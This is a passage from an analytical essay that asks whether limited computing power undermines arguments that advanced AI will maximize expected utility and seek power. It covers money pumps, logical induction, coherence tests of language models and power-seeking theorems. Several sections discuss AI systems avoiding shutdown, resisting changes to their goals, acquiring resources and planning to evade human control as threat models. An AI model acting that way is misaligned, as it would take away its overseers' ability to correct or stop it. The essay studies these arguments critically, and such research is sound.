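They also object that approximation is often as hard as exact solution. This is true of some problems. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a group of people in a network who all know one another that is even 1 per cent as large as the largest such group. But it isn't true of the knapsack problem, their own main example, for which polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best value. How close a machine can come to the best choice therefore varies from problem to problem,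 and can't be inferred from the hardness of exact choice alone.

Small departures from the axioms may not matter much. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) proves for several standard models that a preference which nearly satisfies an axiom such as independence has a utility function close to one of the usual kind. This result covers an agent that makes slight errors everywhere, but it is less reassuring about one that chooses perfectly from most menus and very badly from a few.

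Agents can also avoid much of the calculation. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that habits, plans and rules of thumb can lead an agent to the best act with almost no calculation. Training can similarly give a machine a sense of which options deserve a closer look. These shortcuts work best in situations like those where the agent learned them.

Mathematical research shows how far learned search can go. No algorithm can determine, for every conjecture, whether a proof exists, and even finding proofs of limited length is NP-hard in general. Yet in 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. People who use worst-case theorems to predict what machines will fail to do will probably be surprised again. But finding a proof is easier than optimizing in one respect, because any valid proof will do, while a good plan may still be far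 worse than the best one.

### Would a bracketing agent still seek resources?

Premise 3 supposes that an agent will see the value of something that helps with many of its goals at once. A narrow bracketer, which considers each task alone, might not. Suppose a machine has 100 separate tasks, and buying a second computer would subtract 5 units of utility but add 0.1 units for each task. The purchase would gain 5 units over all the tasks together, but a machine that considers each task alone never buys the computer, because it calculates a loss of 4.9 units each time.

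People often make each choice separately instead of considering their choices together. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68 to 78 per cent of the subjects in its experiments as narrow bracketers and only 6 to 13 per cent as broad ones. Intractability probably doesn't explain this, because laboratory problems are usually small enough to solve as a whole.

A machine with limited time can still consider buying the second computer, which is a hub decision like the choice of city. It can estimate how well each task would go with and without the computer, which takes 200 evaluations, and then compare the totals. Staying switched on has the same structure, since every task may fail if the machine is off. Even ten yes-or-no decisions that each affect all the tasks have only 1,024 combinations, a manageable number. The main instrumental goals in premise 3 are therefore among the easiest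 connections between tasks for a time-limited planner to take into account, although Camara does not draw this conclusion.

Once the machine has a resource, it must divide it among its tasks, which is a knapsack problem. Setting a price on each unit of the resource gives an approximate solution with little computation. The hiker can reproduce the greedy selection by deciding on each of the ten items separately, packing an item only if it is worth more than 1.41 times its weight. This selects items 1 to 5. A machine could use a price in the same way to ration electricity or computing time among tasks that it otherwise plans separately. The price also indicates roughly what more of the resource would be worth, which gives the machine a reason to acquire more.

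AI designers often make an agent's objective a sum over time, with a separate reward for each moment, partly because this reduces the computation needed for planning. Such agents still generally don't bracket their decisions over time, because what an agent does now changes which options it has later. Camara's bracketing theorems assume that no decision affects the options in another. That assumption fails for acquiring resources, which is valuable largely because it gives an agent more options later.

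Bracketing is a stronger check on premise 3 when designers build it in. If a machine has a separate objective and budget for each task, and gets no credit for effects outside that task, its planning never adds up the benefits of a second computer across tasks. It could still seek resources whose benefit within a single task outweighs what it takes to get them.

Limited computing time is also a more serious problem for elaborate plans than for simple instrumental goals. Staying switched on is one decision that affects many others, whereas a plan to evade human control might involve hundreds of steps, each of which works only if many of the others do. The graph of such a plan is dense, so no known method can reliably find the best version, and the machine would have to rely on heuristics that may not work in an unfamiliar situation.

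## Coherence arguments for agents that cannot foresee every consequence

A machine that relies on heuristics will sometimes make conflicting choices. According to premises 1 and 2, advanced machines will eliminate these conflicts, because rivals could otherwise take their money, and will end up choosing as if they maximized expected utility. The standard argument for this assumes more computing power than any program has, and it also faces objections that would apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power.

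### A money pump with three items

Suppose a machine prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will always pay a penny to get the item it prefers. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses this example. The machine starts with an apple and £10:

1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana.
2. It pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot.
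3. It pays a penny to swap the carrot for an apple.

It now has an apple again, but only £9.97. After 333 rounds, it has an apple and one penny. This can't happen to a machine that assigns each item a fixed value, because if the first of three numbers is larger than the second, and the second is larger than the third, the third can't be larger than the first.

Bales reports that philosophers have found money-pump arguments for three of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms: transitivity, completeness and independence. Nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that refuses to run any risk of some terrible outcome violates continuity, and will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of it, a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on. That may be unwise, but each penny reduces the risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Money-pump arguments therefore don't quite show that an agent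 must maximize expected utility, even if it has unlimited computing power. Bales suggests treating continuity as a simplifying assumption instead.

### Seeing the loss in advance

A machine that plans ahead can avoid the loss in the fruit example by working backwards from the last offer. It would swap a carrot for an apple, so accepting the second offer would leave it with an apple in the end, while refusing would leave it with a banana. It prefers the banana, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It pays one penny and ends up with a fruit it prefers to the one it started with.

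But a rival can use a different series of offers against a planner with the same preferences. The machine again starts with an apple:

1. It can pay a penny to keep the apple and end the deal, or continue.
2. It can swap the apple for a carrot and end the deal, or continue.
3. It can swap the apple for a banana, or keep the apple.

The machine can predict that it would take the banana at step 3. At step 2 it would therefore choose between a carrot and a banana, and would take the carrot. At step 1 it must choose between paying a penny for the apple and ending up with a carrot, so it pays. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing every offer. A machine that looks only at the current offer does better here, because it refuses to pay, refuses the carrot and accepts the banana. The rival therefore has to know how far ahead the machine plans.

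Planning ahead is easy with only three offers, but no program can tell for every series of offers whether it ends in a loss, because the terms may depend on whether some other program ever stops. A machine can protect itself in both fruit schemes without any foresight by refusing any item it likes less than one it has already given up or turned down. In the first scheme, it refuses the carrot because it has given up an apple. In the second, it turns down the carrot and must then refuse the banana, so it keeps its apple without paying.

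This rule requires only memory. The machine still has circular preferences, but neither scheme can exploit them. This is a problem for premise 2, which treats freedom from exploitation as a sign of coherence.

### Comparing all the options

The argument also assumes that a machine can compare all its options and remove every cycle. This is easy for a short list. A list of 500 items contains about 20.7 million groups of three, and a computer can check them all in seconds. But the task becomes infeasible, as does finding the best plan, when the options are combinations of many decisions.

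A machine can make its preferences transitive with little computation by scoring every option with one fixed rule. Scores can't form a cycle, so the machine doesn't have to search for one. It is harder to find a quick rule that also reflects what the machine is trying to achieve. For example, Camara's greedy agent got more of what it wanted by breaking the axioms than any equally fast agent could guarantee by obeying them.

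Bales has two replies to the objection that expected-utility maximization is intractable. A machine can describe the world coarsely enough to make the calculation tractable, or it can approximate the ideal. Both replies seem right, but a coarse description can leave out details that matter, and a close approximation takes computing time that the machine could use for something else.

### Betting on an uncalculated digit of pi

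Beliefs can be incoherent too. In a Dutch book argument, an agent's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which it considers a bet on the claim fair. If these prices violate the laws of probability, a rival can offer the agent bets that it finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. Defenders conclude that an agent's degrees of belief ought to obey those laws (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

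The laws of probability require logical omniscience, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A machine that has not calculated the digit might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10. Those probabilities are incoherent, although they look like the most sensible ones available to it.

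To see who could exploit the machine, suppose it will buy or sell ten tickets at ten cents each. Each ticket names a different digit and pays a dollar if that digit is correct. A rival who has calculated the digit can buy the winning ticket and make 90 cents for certain. A rival who hasn't calculated anything has no certain profit. Whatever tickets this rival buys or sells, the average profit over the ten possible digits is zero, because each ticket costs ten cents and pays a dollar in one case out of ten. Any trades that would make money for some digits must therefore lose money for others. Only a rival who can rule out at least one digit can be sure of a profit.

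The machine's loss is like that of someone who bets on a coin toss against a person who has already seen the coin. Bales points out that coherent agents can lose this way too, for example to investors who understand the stock market better. The machine can limit its stakes, spend more time calculating when the stakes are high, and treat a rival's eagerness to bet as evidence that the rival may know more.

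Other inconsistencies are much easier to exploit. If the machine charged 40 cents for a ticket on an odd digit and 40 cents for a ticket on an even one, anyone could buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar without knowing anything about pi. A logically omniscient agent would make neither kind of mistake, but only the second kind takes little computation to find and fix.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* says that nobody can expect probability estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed requiring an agent to respect a logical relationship between two claims only after the agent has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not specify which probabilities the agent should use before then.

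### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues answer this question with a weaker version of the Dutch book test. They allow a rival to make some money, but not an unlimited amount at limited risk, and they consider only rivals that compute quickly. The shorter version of their work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls this a partial solution. It works like a market:

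- Each day, a theorem prover adds some sentences to a list of proved ones.
- The machine sets a price for every sentence. A ticket for a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true, so the price is the machine's probability for it.
- Traders are programs that look at the prices and buy or sell tickets. On day n, a trader can compute for a time that grows at most polynomially with n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it doesn't contradict what the prover has established so far.

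The machine is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. Suppose it always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the prover establishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk and makes another 50 cents every day from then on, so this machine is not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be one. Their algorithm works as follows:

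1. It goes through a list of all the polynomial-time traders, adding another each day.
2. It gives each trader various budgets and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. It combines all these traders into one, with smaller shares for those later in the list. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too.
4. Each day, it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These small gains add up to a limited total, so the combined trader can't exploit the prices.

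Suitable prices exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, they could profit at every price. If they have to move gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which they do neither. Finding such prices is a fixed-point problem, like finding a market equilibrium. A program can solve it because the algorithm needs only approximate prices.

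The price that a logical inductor gives each sentence eventually settles, because a trader could otherwise keep buying the sentence at a low price and selling it at a higher one. The final prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of one dollar for every provable sentence. If a fast program generates an endless series of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if its proof would take far longer to find. If no fast method can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is 7" on day n approaches ten cents. In the long run, this test therefore requires the probability of 1/10 that logical omniscience rules out.

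The algorithm that provides these guarantees is so slow that Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". They give no definite figure because the running time depends on details such as the order of the traders. One reason for the slowness is that, to keep the traders within their budgets, the algorithm has to consider every combination of truth values that the prover hasn't excluded, and each unsettled sentence can double the number of combinations.

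There is also no computable limit on how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar. The price of a sentence with no proof settles below a dollar, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin at some point after the calculated day. By searching for a proof and for such a failure at the same time, the program could determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

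The test also does not restrict what a machine believes early on. If its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a limited amount from those days, though that amount could be more than a real machine owns.

### Learning to choose without logical omniscience

Logical induction gives a machine probabilities but does not choose its actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a test for the choices themselves. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

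- In the long run, its estimates of its own rewards are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a fixed reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of pi is 1, and nothing otherwise. Standard theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Under the two conditions, the agent learns to take the 0.6. One hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 for doing so and is always right, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.6. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn that much. If it can't predict the digits, the bet pays only 0.5 on average,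 so the agent has to take the fixed reward almost every time. If the fixed reward were 0.4, the same reasoning would lead it to take the bet.

An agent can meet the conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise more than they receive therefore run out of money, but a small allowance lets each one bid again from time to time.

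This takes far less computation than logical omniscience. The agent needs only slightly more time than a given limit to consider every hypothesis that runs within that limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent can't do this within the limit itself.

The agent also learns to resist money pumps. If a fast program can identify an option in each round that guarantees a given reward, the agent's average reward in the long run is at least that high. Suppose each round is a complete series of fruit trades, and the agent can always refuse them all and keep its apple. It may lose money at first, but in the long run it does at least as well on average as it would by refusing every trade.

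A logically omniscient agent couldn't handle every decision in this theory, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent can take 0.5 for certain or open a box that contains 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues avoids the contradiction by learning from the rewards it actually receives. It finds the box empty whenever it opens it, so it learns to take the 0.5.

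Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their test would also make an agent's beliefs coherent. Their theory protects the agent from exploitation in the long run but has not been proven to make it coherent, so it supports premise 1 better than premise 2. The agent also considers only the reward for the current decision, so unless each decision covers a whole plan, it has no reason to give up reward now to have more resources later.

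### Is it better to be less incoherent?

Both theories describe what happens in the long run. A machine that will never be fully coherent may still benefit from becoming more coherent. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that, for suitable measures of incoherence, moving directly towards the nearest coherent probabilities makes an agent more accurate and less open to exploitation.

Konek illustrates this in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* with Joshua, who gives heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each. A rival can buy a one-dollar ticket on each outcome from him for a total of 40 cents and collect a dollar, so Joshua is certain to lose 60 cents, or 30 cents per dollar at stake. If he raises both probabilities to 0.4, he loses only 10 cents per dollar, and at 0.5 he loses nothing. His accuracy also improves, however the coin lands. His Brier score, the sum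 of his squared errors, falls from 0.68 to 0.52 and then to 0.50.

Konek objects that being harder to exploit is not the same as making better decisions. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20 per cent of the time. He must choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If he uses his probability of 0.2 for heads, he chooses G, which is the better gamble. If he raises it to 0.5 to become coherent, he values F at 3.5 and G at 2.5, and chooses F. He should have left heads at 0.2 and raised tails to 0.8. Konek repairs the argument by measuring how well probabilities guide decisions instead of how much a rival can extract. If this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence improves both accuracy and guidance.

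A machine with limited computing power also can't always determine how to make its probabilities more coherent. In the pi example, the only fully coherent probabilities are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, so a machine that hasn't calculated the digit can't determine which probabilities to raise and which to lower. The case for approximate coherence is therefore strongest for inconsistencies that a machine can detect, such as Joshua's.

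### Objections that don't depend on computability

Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that expected-utility maximization is an empty description unless we know what the utility function can depend on. For any rule that gives an action for every possible history, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule maximizes this function. Even a robot that only twitches is a maximizer in this sense, and nobody can exploit it, because it has no preferences to exploit.

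The fruit trader can be a maximizer too. Bales notes that it might value having a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, in which case each penny bought what it wanted. Requiring the agent to be a program doesn't rule this out, because a computer can calculate Shah's utility function by running the agent's program.

The best reply is to limit what the utility function can depend on. If the machine cares only about fruit and money, and not about when it has them, it has lost three pence for nothing. Shah accepts that a machine with an explicit utility function would probably pursue recognizable goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple. Shah also agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot. But these are claims about how people build machines, and they don't follow from the coherence theorems. We can therefore infer little about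 a machine's behaviour from Premise 2 without independent evidence about what it values.

Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that money pumps give no reason to expect an AI system to have complete preferences. Suppose a machine has no preference between a painting and a violin, and still has none if a pound is added to either. It could swap a painting and a pound for a violin, and then swap the violin for the painting alone. It would have lost a pound, although it had no objection to either trade. The memory rule from the fruit example prevents this, because the machine refuses the painting alone once it has given up the painting with a pound. Even so, no utility function for paintings, violins and pounds fits its preferences.

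Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour. One possible reason is that a machine with two options must do something, and an observer can count whatever it does as its preference. But what this machine does depends on what it has already given up. A utility function can describe its choices only if the function also depends on the machine's history, and then Shah's objection applies again. Thornley's objection therefore seems to succeed against the strict version of premise 2.

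Bales also doubts premise 1. A money pump is a danger only if some rival knows the machine's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Rivals often have easier methods, such as fraud and threats, which also work on coherent agents. Many successful organizations are exploitable in theory. If three members of a company's board rank three plans differently, majority votes can favour the first plan over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the danger is small or the benefits outweigh it.

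Removing a cycle also takes effort that developers could use to make the machine better at something else. A machine with circular preferences might also object to designing a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to replace C with A, which the original machine considers a change for the worse.

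A defender of premise 1 can reply that AI systems are more exposed than company boards. Many copies of the same model may be in use at once, and a rival can test one copy thousands of times and use any weakness it finds against all the others. Bales mentions the related possibility that a rival might get hold of a machine's source code. This reply works for weaknesses that such tests can find, but it gives no reason to expect coherence in situations that rivals can't easily create.

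### How coherent are language models?

If any behaviour maximizes some utility function, a useful test of coherence has to fix the options in advance. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, which of two events each model would prefer, and required an answer of "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to find the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

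They then looked for a utility function that explained the answers. Their statistical model gives each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.25, the language model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

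More capable models were more coherent by several measures:

- **Cycles:** In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen groups of three events formed a cycle. With random answers, a quarter of them would.
- **Fit:** The utility functions predicted the answers of larger models more accurately.
- **Gambles:** The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves.
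- **Open questions:** The researchers also asked questions without listing the options, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the accuracy of these predictions increased with scale. This is some evidence for the mentalist reading of utility, on which utilities are real parts of the agent. But a model's internal activity can contain information that has no effect on its choices, so the result doesn't prove that the models calculate with utilities.

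One of Bales's reasons for doubt is evidence that many animals obey the axioms more closely than humans do. He suggests that more intelligent agents may be less coherent because their preferences are more complicated. The test results count against this, since the more capable models had fewer preference cycles.

There are still good reasons not to treat the models as expected-utility maximizers. A cycle rate of 1 per cent among 500 events would leave about 200,000 cycles, and a rival would need only one to exploit the model. The stated preferences also concerned imaginary events, with nothing at stake. The test required a choice between A and B and did not allow "no preference" as an answer, so it can't settle Thornley's objection. In the open questions, which are closer to real behaviour, even the largest models may have failed to name their favourite option almost 40 per cent of the time.

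One of the paper's own results suggests that a money pump may be possible. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, which means that a one-month delay matters much more if it starts now than if it starts in a year. Larger models generally fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. They emphasize that such models give considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting also makes preferences change as time passes.

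Suppose a machine divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. It values $1,000 in twelve months at $294 and $1,100 in thirteen months at $306, so it will pay a dollar to swap the first for the second. A year later, the $1,000 is due immediately and is worth $1,000 to the machine, while the $1,100 is due in a month and is worth $917, so it will pay another dollar to swap back. It has then paid two dollars to end up with the payment it had at the start. A language model would be vulnerable to the same scheme if it applied this discounting whenever someone asked.

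These models date from early 2025 or before. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and, if the trend has continued, have even fewer cycles. But comparing two short descriptions takes little calculation, so such tests are weak evidence about coherence in long plans or in beliefs about hard mathematical questions, where limited computing power matters most.

### A weaker claim about coherence

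Bales concludes that the danger of exploitation will push advanced AI systems towards expected-utility maximization, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk, but not necessarily very close to it. The work on limited reasoners lets us predict more specifically that a machine under competitive pressure will tend to lose an inconsistency if the machine or its rivals have enough computing power to find it, and if keeping it would be worse for the machine than fixing it.

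Programs such as logical inductors and the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues can meet this standard, at least in the long run. The standard allows a machine to give each possible value of an uncalculated digit of pi a probability of 1/10, but not to sell one ticket on the digit being odd and another on it being even for 40 cents each. It also allows incomplete preferences, and circular ones if the machine can easily avoid losing money because of them.

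Under this weaker claim, how coherent a machine needs to be depends on its rivals. Faster computers would help a machine find its own inconsistencies, but they would also help its rivals find the ones it missed. People with much less computing power might be unable to find any, so the machine would look perfectly coherent to them. They still couldn't conclude that it maximizes a simple utility function, because its remaining inconsistencies could be in the complicated or unfamiliar situations they are least able to check.

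## Which instrumental goals survive without perfect optimization

A machine can be inconsistent in many ways and still have reason to stay switched on. Premise 3 is about the resources, survival and stable goals of ideal agents. But some instrumental goals need very little optimization, and one of them makes sense only for an agent that is not ideal.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics and acquire four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) also expected nearly all of them to resist changes to their utility functions and to guard against anything that would distort how they measure utility. He argued informally, inferring what agents with most goals will do from what would help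 with a typical goal.

### An agent with four outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and gets a reward that depends on the state. The power of a state is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good averages 1/2, because it is stuck with the reward of that one state. An agent that can settle in the better of two states averages 2/3.

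Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. In suitable environments, keeping more options open is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, avoiding permanent shutdown is also optimal for at least half. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, although few resemble the game's real score.

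A smaller example shows how much of this depends on optimality. An agent has two buttons. The left one leads to outcome A, and the right one lets it choose between B, C and D. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties and each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

| How the agent chooses | How often it presses right |
|---|---|
| Inspects all four outcomes and takes the best | 3/4 |
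| Inspects two outcomes at random and takes the better | 3/4 |
| Inspects all four outcomes and takes the worst | 3/4 |
| Always inspects A and B and takes the better | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin to pick a button | 1/2 |
| Sees only A | Never |

The agent that inspects two outcomes at random looks at A half the time, and A is the better one in half of those cases, so it presses left a quarter of the time. It often misses the best outcome, yet it presses right 3/4 of the time, just as the optimal agent does. The agent that looks for the worst outcome does too. The 3/4 figure comes from a search that treats all four outcomes alike, so it is not a sign of competence.

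An uneven search can remove the bias even if the agent is fairly thorough. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a satisficer inspects A first. It accepts the first reward above 0.5, or the best of the four if none is above 0.5. It presses right 31 times in 64, or about 48 per cent of the time. If it inspected the outcomes in random order, it would again press right 75 per cent of the time.

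Real planners usually examine the next few steps more closely than later ones. Shutdown is an immediate outcome, while the benefits of staying on often come only after further choices. A short-sighted planner may therefore avoid shutdown less reliably than an ideal one.

### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the assignment of rewards to outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a larger set B if some fixed change, such as swapping two rewards, turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n changes do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

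When the optimal agent prefers the left button, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D always makes it choose the right one, so at least three times as many arrangements of the rewards favour the right button as the left. For the agent that compares only A and B, only the swap with B always does this, so the theorem guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour the right button as the left. No swap can redirect the agent that sees only A.

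Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorem covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, pick at random among all options above a threshold, or choose better options with higher probability. None of these agents has to find an exact maximum, so the theorems about uncomputable or intractable maxima do little to weaken the statistical version of premise 3. This conclusion is an inference, since Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss computability.

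Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards outside could redirect it. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword, while the first room contains only a key. It learns to leave the first room if the sword earns more points than the key. If the key earns more, it may learn to stay, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can learn many different tasks. If so, machines will acquire the tendency long before they are close to optimal.

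The theorem has limits that its authors acknowledge. They do not see how to apply it to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states. It also counts settings, and does not imply that designers are equally likely to choose each one.

### Objections to counting

Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney question how much such results can predict about real machines. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an ideally rational agent with random desires about how the whole world might turn out. In a single choice between two options, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings resources or survival. But in other decisions, Gallow finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, keep its desires, and prefer options that allow more choices later.

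The last bias resembles the preference for the right button. Suppose the agent is offered one prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With ten prizes of random value, the agent waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best.

An option that leaves more choices open can also be more dangerous. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of the plans open to it begin with a round of roulette. Gallow also doubts that eliminating humanity would give a machine more choices, since other agents create many of the choices it faces.

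These results assume that how much the agent values one world gives no information about how much it values another. This is a strange assumption for many goals. For example, a machine that wants paperclips values a world with 1,001 of them almost exactly as much as a world with 1,000, and it needs metal and electricity for both. Assuming such independence removes the regularities that make resources useful. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replies to such criticism by asking which other distribution of desires the critics would use. This is a fair question, and any answer has to assume something about what machines will want, which supports Gallow's conclusion that the matter needs empirical work.

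Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering resources first. Defenders can reply that these drawbacks shrink as machines become more capable. This is plausible for delays, but a machine may also have preferences about side effects, and greater capability does not weaken those preferences.

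Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a case for catastrophe has to show that machines will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. The theorem about shutdown doesn't show that machines would go that far, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

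In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example with two buttons, suppose the left one leads to a choice between ten ways of counting sheep. If all the rewards are independent, the agent presses left ten times out of 13. A sensible agent would presumably treat the ten ways as equivalent and give them the same reward. It would then press right three quarters of the time, as before. But in that case, the number of states in a model does not determine what the agent will do.

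The best reply is to count outcomes as distinct only if the agent values them differently. A machine with goals in the outside world can reach many such outcomes if it stays on, but perhaps only one in Dreamland. The argument then holds for such machines, but it depends on an assumption about their goals.

Thorstad also objects that counting ignores how agents get their values. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, the number of possible crimes does not show that she was ever likely to prefer robbery. Similarly, the share of reward functions that favour resisting shutdown is not the probability that training will produce a machine that resists. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection succeeds against treating 3/4 as a forecast. The theorems better support the claim that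 designers cannot expect a machine to accept shutdown unless something in its training favours that.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about every gamble available in the other, and more. A maximizer with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, a maximizer is practically certain to prefer it and will take a small enough risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a surviving machine can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed machine can do.

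But Tarsney proves that no such ranking covers every pair of positions. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome |
|---|---|---|
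| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent's goals determine which position gives it more useful power. Those goals matter less if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost every goal. Tarsney thinks the convergence result may predict little in a world of many strong rivals. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. If friends order a pizza together and each would accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

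All of these objections would apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power. Gallow also mentions an objection that applies only to limited machines, that a larger menu takes longer to consider. Suppose a machine has time to inspect only two options. On a menu of two good options, it always gets a good one. If someone adds 98 worthless options and the machine inspects two at random, it finds a good one only about 4 per cent of the time. More options can therefore harm a limited agent, although it can avoid this particular harm by remembering which options were good.

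### Computing power and self-improvement

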